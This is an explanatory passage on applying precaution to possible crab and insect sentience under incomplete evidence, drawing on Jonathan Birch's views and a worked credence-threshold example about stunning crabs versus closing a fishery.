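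### Precaution before the evidence is complete

The evidence on whether crabs and insects are sentient will be incomplete for a long time, and people have to decide how to treat them in the meantime. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks we should consider precautions once the evidence shows a realistic possibility that an animal is sentient, without waiting for proof. He thinks the precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants ordinary citizens to help decide what is proportionate because the decision involves values as well as science.

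The formula for the drug inspector shows why this can be reasonable at a low credence. Suppose that stunning a crab before boiling it causes a loss of 1 if the crab feels nothing, and that failing to stun it causes a loss of 49 if it feels pain. Stunning is then worthwhile for anyone whose credence that crabs feel pain is above 0.02. Closing the fishery might cause a loss of 50 if crabs feel nothing and prevent a loss of 50 if they feel pain, so the threshold would be 0.5. Someone with a credence of 0.3 should stun the crabs and leave the fishery open.

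Under a precautionary approach, the cost of protecting animals bears on whether to protect them, not on whether they feel anything. A fisherman who fears for his living can argue that closing the fishery would cost 200, not 50, and that the threshold should be 0.8. He can also object to the means premise by arguing that stunning doesn't work on crabs. He doesn't need to argue that crabs feel nothing, and if he does argue that, he should give evidence about crabs.

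People on the other side can misuse precaution just as easily. British law has recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient since 2022. A legislature can take precautions at a credence well short of certainty, so the law is not new evidence that lobsters suffer, though campaigners may be tempted to cite it as proof. Anyone who wants to know whether they suffer still has to look at the studies, and should be ready to relax the precautions if better studies suggest they don't.
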